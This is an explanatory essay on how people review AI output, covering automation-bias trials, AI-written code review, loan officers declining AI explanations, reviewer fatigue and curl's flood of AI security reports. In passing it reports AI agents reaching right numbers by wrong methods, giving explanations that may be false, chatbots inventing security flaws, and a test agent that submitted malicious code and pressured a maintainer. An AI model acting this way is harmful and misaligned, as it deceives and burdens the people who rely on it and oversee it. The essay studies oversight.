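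The first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the trial, so the participants who answered first often had the right diagnosis and then gave it up. Their confidence in those answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the machine. The physicians could only replay the same recording, whereas a programmer can often settle such a disagreement by running a test.

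It is also not obvious how much participants should have relied on the AI. In the first block, participants with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided first answers, so they would have done better to ignore it. To choose correctly, they had to know how reliable the AI was at that moment, and most of them did not notice its reliability changing.

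The trial has limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. A physician in a clinic would know more about the patient, but would also be more tired and have less time. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the bad advice may not be the only cause of the steep fall in accuracy there. The system also only classified sounds, and a reviewer would have far more to check in the work of an agent that has taken fifty steps.

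### The right number from the wrong method

In both experiments, the researchers could define failure as a wrong answer, but some work can be faulty even when the answer is right. The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited tests agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. Its scientists examine the results and logs to decide whether the agent used a method they would accept.

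The agent that used one fly to represent a whole group was supposed to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on versus off. Passi and Singh describe its result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The shortcut discarded the differences between flies, which the scientists needed to judge the result.

The one-frame error in the leg-movement task is even harder to see. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can attach every label to the neighbouring video frame, and the program will still run without an error message. The labels are also meaningful only while the fly is walking, because a fly moves its legs when grooming too. So the scientist has to check that the leg data line up with a separate record of when the fly walked.

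Thinking of that check requires knowing something about both flies and file formats. As with the refund test in the billing task, the reviewer has to work out where this particular piece of work could go wrong. Passi and Singh say that asking the agent to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute, because the explanation can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect. These cases are too few to show how often agents get the right result by a bad method. The laboratory had also designed the tasks itself and made time to go through the logs, and a user who delegates a task to save time will probably do neither.

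### Twice as much code and no more reversals

If people are this bad at checking, a company that relies on them to review code written mostly by agents should soon be in trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this might have happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the goal was set, and AI had written about 90 percent of them.

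The expected rise in failures did not appear. The share of pull requests that reverted a change, undoing it after the merge, fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were busier afterwards, but they were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment, which looks more like a lack of time.

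The flat revert rate is therefore poor evidence that human review was adequate. The agents' code may have needed little correction, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. Some defects may also still be in the product. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. A billing function that ignores refunds could run for months before a customer disputed an invoice, and a developer might then patch it instead of reverting it.

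He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects, that the share of changes reverted shrinks as total volume grows, and that the changes the company labels as AI-written may be the safer ones. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They cannot tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new mistakes. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and the data support that much.

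Two studies of open-source software looked for defects after code was merged and reached different results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes was 46 percent higher for agents' lines. The agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses.

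The difference may come partly from timing. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, only six months after the release of the agent that wrote most of the pull requests they collected, so many defects had little time to surface. Xia and Miller also chose projects with sustained use of agents. A count of reverts, like the one at He and colleagues' company, could stay flat under either result because most corrections do not undo a whole change.

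People can catch defects only in code they review, and how often they review it varies. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, got no review, and that the reviews that did take place came largely from other AI agents. Human review is more common in open-source projects run by AI developers and large organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in these projects another person reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI authorship, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it.

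Review seems to help even when reviewers miss a lot. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6 percent more maintenance work on the agents' code. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so the lack of review may not explain all of the extra work. At the company that doubled its output, the most direct way to find out how much review helps would be for experienced developers to reread a random sample of the changes their colleagues had approved without comment.

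## Loan officers who chose not to see an AI's reasons

A programmer who misses a silent defect in code may have wanted to find it but lacked the skill or time. Willingness to check is easier to judge when checking takes little of either. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers using an AI's default predictions, and offered to show them how the AI had reached its prediction. The explanation was free, but more than half declined it. People who earned more when the borrower repaid were especially likely to decline.

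### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, recruited 2,512 people online for the main experiment. Participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses, and saw details such as each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

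The loans were real and came from a private American lender. Under Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), a participant's choice decided the two applications only if a random draw selected that response. The plan excluded anyone who did not understand this rule.

Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Half would receive a fixed 50 cents whatever happened to the loan. The others would earn a dollar only if the borrower repaid, so they shared the lender's interest in repayment.

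The most detailed explanation offered used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. SHAP measures how much adding a fact changes the prediction, averaged over every combination of the other facts. Suppose a model predicts a 20 percent chance of default with no information about a borrower, 50 percent from income alone, 40 percent from race alone and 90 percent from both. Income adds 30 points by itself and 50 on top of race, an average of 40. Race adds 20 points by itself and 40 on top of income, an average of 30. A loan officer who saw this breakdown would know that the borrower's race accounted for 30 of the 70 points added to her predicted risk.

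Chan also varied what participants expected to find. Some read a hint that the AI might have used demographic details, some read a hint about financial details, and some got no hint. For another group, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

### What the bonus changed

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an article about the December 2025 version of the paper, reports that roughly 80 percent of participants chose to see the prediction and only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation. The repayment bonus made people more likely to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the reasons behind it. The prediction result probably comes from fewer people, because the plan let only a quarter of participants choose whether to see predictions.

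Altiorem reports that avoidance rose by 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a rise of about 10 points among participants whose instructions drew attention to fairness. The difference between the two bonus schemes almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6 percent, which implies a rise from about 18 to about 26 percent. The result held after Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was, so they were not overriding it merely because they trusted its predictions less. But about three quarters of them still followed a recommendation they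 knew was based partly on race and gender.

### Discomfort, indifference or haste

Chan interprets the avoidance as willful ignorance, which *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) describes as avoiding information about the effects of one's actions to have an excuse to be selfish. A loan officer who never learns that the AI marked a borrower down because of her race can collect the bonus and still think of himself as fair.

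Participants may simply have wanted to save time, which could account for much of the overall refusal. More than half of them declined to see the AI's reasons, and the bonus accounts for only nine or ten points of difference between the two groups. But saving time does not explain why the bonus mattered, because reading took as long under either bonus scheme. It also does not explain why the bonus mattered mainly when demographics were involved, as there is no obvious reason why reading about race and gender would take longer than reading about a phone number.

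Indifference is a more serious alternative explanation. Someone who cares only about the bonus already knows what to do when one borrower has a 10 percent risk and the other 90 percent, so she might skip the explanation because it is useless to her, not because it makes her uncomfortable. The version with financial reasons does not rule this out, since those reasons could help her judge whether the prediction was right. Explanations that mention a phone number are a better test because they are no more useful for earning the bonus than ones that mention race, yet people with a stake in repayment hardly avoided them more than the others did.

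People may also fail to see when an explanation would help them. Chan tested this in a separate experiment with no conflict between money and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid and could buy an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label, which might have been due to a two-year gap in employment. They stated the most they would pay, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. In its standard form, a random draw sets the price, and participants buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated. Since that amount determines only whether they buy, and not the price, they do best by stating it honestly.

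Participants then learned, at no cost, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. The amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent, although the new information should have made it more valuable. If the AI had labelled the borrower high risk because of the gap, they could now discount the label, and if it had some other reason, they could keep relying on it. The amount rose, by 23.7 percent, only when participants were taken through this reasoning in a short tutorial.

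This mistake could be one reason so many people in the loan experiment turned down the explanation, whichever bonus they had. It doesn't account for why a repayment bonus would make them avoid information about race in particular. The two problems also need different remedies, because a tutorial can show a reviewer that an explanation is useful but may not help if she avoids it because she suspects what it contains.

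### How much avoidance is self-serving

Chan's experiment follows a line of research that began with *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber. In the standard version, a participant decides how to divide money with someone else. She knows which option pays her more, but sees what the other person would get only if she chooses to. Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 such decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of participants left the information hidden, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had it.

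People who don't look at the other person's payment have no reason to take less for themselves, whatever kept them from looking, so their selfish choices do not prove that they stayed ignorant in order to be selfish. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) separated the motives by having 878 people make several kinds of choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 percent did not look at what the charity would get. When they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given, 20.4 percent did not look, although they had nothing to gain. Even when one option was better for a charity, with no trade-off, 13.5 percent did not look.

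Tho Pesch and colleagues estimated from each person's pattern of choices that about 21 percent of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake did so to be selfish without appearing so. About 33 percent seemed inattentive, and 19 percent seemed to dislike making trade-offs. The categories are rough. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, reached a similar conclusion with 6,421 participants. They found that wanting to look good, to oneself or to others, contributed to avoidance, but much less than they thought people would expect.

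Inattention is a poor explanation for Chan's main result, because random assignment should have made the two groups equally inattentive. A dislike of trade-offs is harder to rule out. The repayment bonus gives participants a personal gain to weigh against fairness, and they may prefer to avoid that choice even if they don't care about appearing virtuous. The evidence that the bonus caused people to avoid the explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it did. Whatever the reason, avoidance is a problem for an employer because the reviewer has not seen the AI's explanation.

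### When a machine makes the harmful choice

People can also avoid an uncomfortable decision by giving it to a machine. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven. Participants could delegate the choice, knowing they would then not learn the outcome. In the larger of two studies, 27.8 percent delegated when the choice would come from an AI and 18.3 percent when it would come from another person. The outcome stayed hidden in both cases, so a wish not to know it cannot explain the difference. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting the AI when they would rather not decide.

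*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) studied a situation closer to that of an overseer who profits from a machine's output. In the game, one player could take money from another (described in the slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023). In one version, an algorithm first proposed an amount and the player could reduce it. Players tended to take advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions instead of correcting them. They had no need to avoid information, because they could already see the proposal. Krügel and colleagues conclude that it would be safer to let people decide and have the machine correct them.

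Seeing exactly what a machine will do may not stop people from using it to cheat, either. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, had 788 people instruct an algorithm that reported die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more money. Participants set a seven-point slider from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Half could preview what the algorithm would report at each setting. They explored and understood the preview, but asked for about as much cheating as those without it (an average setting of 4.28 against 4.09). Relabelling the ends of the slider "honesty" and "cheating" had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 4.80 to 3.56. Telling a loan officer in plain words that the AI is penalising a borrower for her race may therefore do more good than showing a chart of SHAP values.

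### An overseer who earns more by not looking

A bank gives loan officers a reason to overlook discrimination when it rewards them for repaid loans and also relies on them to notice discrimination. A sales manager on commission has a similar conflict of interest when she reviews an AI agent that sends misleading offers to customers. Anyone who uses an agent to get work done and is also its only overseer may have one too. Such a person has an easier excuse for not looking than Chan's participants had, because reading the agent's log takes effort.

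Chan's experiment supports this concern but can't show how large the effect would be at work. Participants made a brief online decision for a bonus of at most a dollar. A real commission is a stronger temptation, but a loan officer also has training and must consider colleagues, reputation and anti-discrimination law. The predictions were also unusually clear-cut. An officer comparing risks of 30 and 40 percent would have more reason to ask where the numbers came from.

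The finding is also limited to explanations that might show participants they were profiting from unfairness to someone else. The effect largely disappeared when that possibility was removed. The danger is therefore in errors that harm someone else while benefiting the reviewer, or at least not hurting her. The finding gives no reason to expect a developer to avoid learning that an agent has deleted her own files. If her bonus depends on the output, she should be more eager to find mistakes that would reduce the bonus.

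Giving the review to someone with no stake in the output would remove this motive if the reviewer is independent, which is also a difficulty for audit firms that depend on their clients' fees. But it would not ensure that the reviewer looks at the explanation. Roughly half of the people with a fixed bonus in Chan's experiment still declined to see it, judging by the overall rate and the gap between the groups. Another option is to pay reviewers for the checking itself. An employer could also display the explanation automatically, though most of Chan's participants followed the AI even after learning that it had used race and gender.

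People do not readily accept chosen ignorance as an excuse. Chan also let participants reduce the bonuses of people who had a stake in repayment and had followed the biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, the penalties came to 13.3 percent of earnings and were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. An employer could make use of this reaction by recording whether a reviewer opened the explanation before approving a loan. The record would show who never opened the explanation, but not whether those who opened it had read it.

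## Strain, boredom and blame among people who review AI work

The people in Chan's loan experiment made only a few quick decisions, but people who review AI output for a living do it day after day. Whether they keep doing it depends partly on how the work affects them.

### Tired workers and the wish to quit

In early 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about their use of AI. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues named the resulting exhaustion. Workers whose use of AI demanded a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026).

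Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14 percent of AI users in the same survey said they had felt mentally fatigued by using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Of these, 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of the others.

These are self-reports, and the link between fatigue and quitting is only a correlation. The question's wording attributes the fatigue to AI, so a person who already dislikes her job may be more likely both to answer yes and to leave. The workers most at risk were early adopters and people with a reputation as high performers, who may have heavier workloads and better offers elsewhere. The group is also small. Fourteen percent of 1,488 is 208 people at most, and 34 percent of them is about 70. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, and consultancies sell the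 remedies it recommends, such as redesigning roles and training staff.

The survey's definition of oversight also matters. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting a language model's text, and the example of low oversight is leaving an agent to finish administrative tasks. The low-oversight group may have felt better because it was hardly checking anything. Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks also reported less exhaustion. An employer who judged these arrangements only by how staff felt would choose the one with the least review.

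A one-time survey cannot show whether people get used to the strain. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI tools increased employees' workloads and burnout. This suggests that strain builds up over time, although the burnout came from AI-assisted work in general, not from reviewing alone.

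### Too much to verify or too little to do

Hallsworth describes two opposite problems for reviewers. The first, the verification burden, is the exhausting effort of judging work that the reviewer did not create, based on reasoning she cannot inspect. The second, vigilance atrophy, comes from having too little to do. A radiologist signs off on scans that an AI has already read, or a compliance officer approves transactions that a model has already sorted, and after a while neither is paying much attention.

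Hallsworth thinks language models make both problems worse, because they sound as if they are carefully checking their own work. When a model hedges and explains its reasoning, the reviewer relaxes. Once she discovers that the explanations can be made up, she has to treat every fluent answer with suspicion, which is tiring.

An overloaded reviewer needs fewer systems to supervise and some hours away from oversight work, while a bored one needs more to do, perhaps including some of the AI's tasks so that she keeps her skills. Hallsworth points out that the same person can face both problems on the same day. An employer who adds practice cases to keep reviewers alert could therefore add to the strain on those who are already exhausted.

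He also expects some professionals to resent the job. A weaver who lost her loom to a machine could still judge the cloth, but a radiologist who supervises an AI no longer does the interpreting, which may have been the part she was proud of. She might start rejecting the AI's conclusions out of boredom or spite, and would look diligent in a log of overrides. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she would have the power to intervene but not the intention to reduce risk.

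This last possibility is speculation, as Hallsworth acknowledges. The evidence for boredom is stronger, and comes from decades of research on automation and a small workshop study in which people were bored even though they had far too much to check.

### What twelve graders wanted from the job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. Half came from computer science and half from psychology. Each received a printed sample solution and 82 student answers with the AI's marks, and had 20 minutes to find the errors, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

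Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon saw that they could not finish and that this saved nothing over ordinary grading. They reported feeling frustrated, unsupported, bored, tired or useless. One participant looked only at tests with full marks, as the most efficient way to find points the AI had awarded wrongly, and felt bad about taking points away from students.

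Another participant in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the work more than the others did. Faas and colleagues then had each group design the screen it would like to use for the job. The groups wanted a clear idea of their role, information about where the AI was strong or weak, a contribution that mattered, and contact with other people.

Some participants' designs would change how a reviewer works. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to regrade everything. One participant wanted to begin with the answers about which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Another group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors. Faas and colleagues drew on these ideas and on research into what makes jobs satisfying to list twelve points for designers to consider,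 including variety, feedback, freedom to choose a method and a tolerable workload.

Nobody measured how many grading errors the participants caught, with or without the features they wanted, and a more enjoyable method can catch fewer. Several participants liked the idea of checking the tests that were easiest or most fun. The reviewer who rescued failing students would have left undeserved high marks uncorrected. Two groups wanted a friendly character to represent the AI, and Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI might bias the reviewer in its favour. The participants were also researchers and students who spent 20 minutes on the task, so whether the features they preferred would keep people interested still needs to be tested over months of real grading.

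One of their complaints probably does apply to other work. They had a goal they could not reach, and nobody had told them which smaller goal would be good enough.

### How better reports wore out curl's maintainers

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its maintainers, who decide which changes go into the program, also examine reports from outsiders who believe they have found a security flaw. They do not supervise the AI systems behind these reports. But they have to read what a machine wrote and work out whether it is true, and unlike most employees they can stop.

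For several years, curl paid rewards to people who reported real flaws. More than 15 percent of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 people sent in so many flaws invented by chatbots that the share fell below 5 percent. The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

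According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the invented flaws had practically disappeared by spring. Removing the money may have helped, but the AI systems had also improved. Accurate reports were harder on the maintainers than false ones, because a false report only has to be rejected, while a real flaw requires someone to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish a warning to users.

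By late May, curl's maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his working days on the reports, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. No law required the maintainers to continue, but they felt responsible for software they had helped put into so many devices. Stenberg also takes criticism of curl personally and sells support contracts that commit him to providing secure releases.

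The curl maintainers then refused any security reports in July. Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that if an emergency came up, "we get to read about it in August", unless the person reporting it had a paid support contract. At least three other projects, libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint, followed with their own pauses.

The pause conflicted with a rule of the international system that assigns CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known security flaws. curl belongs to this system, and Stenberg explained in *Daniel's week* of June 20, 2026 that if someone publicly discloses a flaw that needs a number, members must respond within 72 hours or the organisation above them will assign it. He considered the risk tiny and was content to let that organisation step in. Issuing a number would not repair the flaw, though, and the rule could not ensure that the people who understand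 the code would attend to it.

*What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief as almost immediate. The maintainers returned to reviewing new features and fixing details they had neglected, and remembered why they enjoyed the work. No emergency arose, and Stenberg knew of no harm when the month ended, though he said it was too early to be sure. No new support customers signed up during the month, even though a contract was the only way to get a flaw looked at.

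When submissions reopened in August, the backlog the maintainers had feared did not arrive. They received seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real flaw of low severity, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026. But in October, reports came in at about ten a day for a time, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl's key maintainers had been "brought to the brink". From 26 October, people had to post all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone could help assess and repair them. Attackers can also read the posts, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the repair. The change has therefore shifted some of the burden from tired reviewers to the people who use curl.

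In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected security flaws in a single message. The maintainers had signed up for the service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict on the reported flaw | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security consequence | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a proposed repair that would have created the flaw | 1 |

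Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, and nearly two weeks later 11 of the bugs had still not been fixed. Most were of a kind that no user had ever run into. The maintainers had also adopted a stricter definition of a security flaw, so the number of confirmed flaws is lower than it would have been a year earlier. Stenberg's reason is sensible, since treating a harmless oddity as a security flaw makes work for everyone who uses the software. But overloaded reviewers can also reduce their work by changing the standard, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they changed it to improve it or to save themselves work. Stenberg is now considering leaving the scanning programme.

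curl is one project, described mainly by its founder, and in 2025 it received far more bad reports than comparable projects did. Still, its history is a warning against assuming that more accurate AI will make review easier. The maintainers could ignore nonsense with a clear conscience, but they couldn't ignore true reports.

### Projects that refuse outside contributions

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, used to enjoy reviewing code from outsiders because it taught him new techniques and brought in new people. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says that the number and size of contributions have overwhelmed him over the past year. Some contributors submit more than ten in a day. When he comments on one, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes, and he doubts that either side learns anything.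 He now plans to concentrate on contributions from people who use the software.

Other projects have gone further. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that in August 2025 Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI, and that five months later it started accepting AI-generated code only from maintainers or for problems the project had already agreed to work on. tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes every outside proposal. Ladybird, a web browser, stopped taking public proposals in June 2026, and *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) lists OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, among the projects that closed off outside contributions. GitHub had already given maintainers a setting to turn proposals off, which its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source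 Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool for finding mistakes in JavaScript code, ended its programme for paying contributors in November.

On 11 November, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. The list doesn't show how common such bans are, because it includes only projects that have them. Some large projects, such as Hugging Face's transformers library, explicitly welcome AI-assisted work.

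Many of the maintainers who restrict outside contributions are enthusiastic users of AI themselves, but they resent checking work that its sender has not bothered to read. Ghostty's founder called his policy an "anti-idiot stance" and said that many of the project's maintainers use AI every day. Latent Space's *PR not welcome* reports that the maintainers of tldraw and another project, Flue, would rather have their own agents write the changes. Lamb says that he can go back and forth with an AI himself, and that a person who only passes messages along adds work.

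Their preference also makes sense for review, because a maintainer who directs the agent knows what she asked for. But a project that refuses outsiders loses people who might notice what the maintainers overlook. In the automated setups that Latent Space describes, agents reproduce a problem, write the fix and review it before a person approves the result, which puts that person back in the position of someone answering a permission prompt.

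Maintainers may even have to withstand pressure from an AI agent. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and then pressured the project's maintainer.

### The person closest to the machine

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them if they miss something. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

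On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one.

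The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

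Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have braked and watching the road was her job. But Uber had assigned her alone to a long, monotonous watch, like that of Mackworth's radar operators, over a machine that seldom needed her to intervene. Whoever designed the job is to blame to the extent that it made attention impossible.

A doctor who works with AI faces a different risk, because the AI's findings are recorded. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 73 percent sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed it, 50 percent did, which was not reliably different from the 56 percent when the radiologist had used no AI. The lung cancer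 case showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

Working with an AI therefore left the radiologist worse off if the AI was right, and not clearly better off if it was wrong. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the 73 percent to 49 percent in the brain bleed case, but made little difference in the lung cancer case. The participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates.

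*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, which varied the AI's advice and whether a doctor followed it. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard treatment, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment brought no similar protection.

A doctor who took both results seriously would have good reason to order another scan whenever the AI flagged something. This would be cautious, but she would be deferring to the AI to protect herself instead of checking its work. Patients would undergo unnecessary tests, and if most of the alarms were false, her own judgement would count for less and less.

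Accountability can make people more careful when they are able to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Imposed accountability made no significant difference for professional pilots, however. The students could also check the aid against reliable instruments, and answering to an experimenter is much milder than facing a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

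None of these experiments included an option to refuse the job, so they cannot show whether expected blame drives reviewers away. Comments from Faas and colleagues' participants hint at how it might. Participants in one group said they felt bad partly because they were responsible for grades that an AI had assigned, while a participant in another group felt safer because she could share responsibility with the AI. Hallsworth adds that people feel less responsible when they believe they have lost control over the outcome. If so, punishing reviewers who have no real control may discourage them from serving without making them more attentive.

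curl's maintainers were free to walk away, and for a month they did, under the weight of conscience and workload alone. Had they also faced personal liability for every flaw they missed, they would have had a further reason to stay away in August. An employee has less freedom to refuse, but she can look for another job or approve whatever the AI recommends. Before accepting a post as a named overseer, which European law requires deployers of some AI systems to fill, a sensible candidate would want to know whether she could stop the system and how much time she would have to examine it.

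## Paying people to check an AI that is almost always right

An employer whose reviewers are bored or worn out might try paying them more for careful work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, a reviewer of a reliable AI spends nearly all her effort on output that was already correct, so it takes far more money to keep her attentive. A company may then delay adopting the AI, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps its staff engaged. Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* similarly predicts that people can get worse results with a better algorithm than with a poorer one, because they put in less effort.

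### How rare errors weaken the incentive

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the argument a general mathematical form. The AI's error rate is p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 (accepting whatever the AI produced) and 1 (checking as carefully as possible). If the AI is wrong, she notices and corrects the mistake with probability q(e), which rises with effort at a diminishing rate and reaches 1 at full effort. The burden of her effort, in time and tedium, is c(e), and each extra bit of effort adds at least as much to it as the last. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − q(e)). The employer can't observe her effort and pays according to whether final answers are correct.

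In the simplest case, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, a reviewer who is paid a reward R for every correct answer expects to earn R(1 − p + pe) per task, minus the cost e²/2. More effort raises her expected reward at the rate pR and her cost at the rate e, so her best choice is e = pR. To get an effort of one half, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate p | Reward R per correct answer | Expected pay per task | AI errors caught in 10,000 tasks | Pay per error caught |
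|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 500 | 95 |
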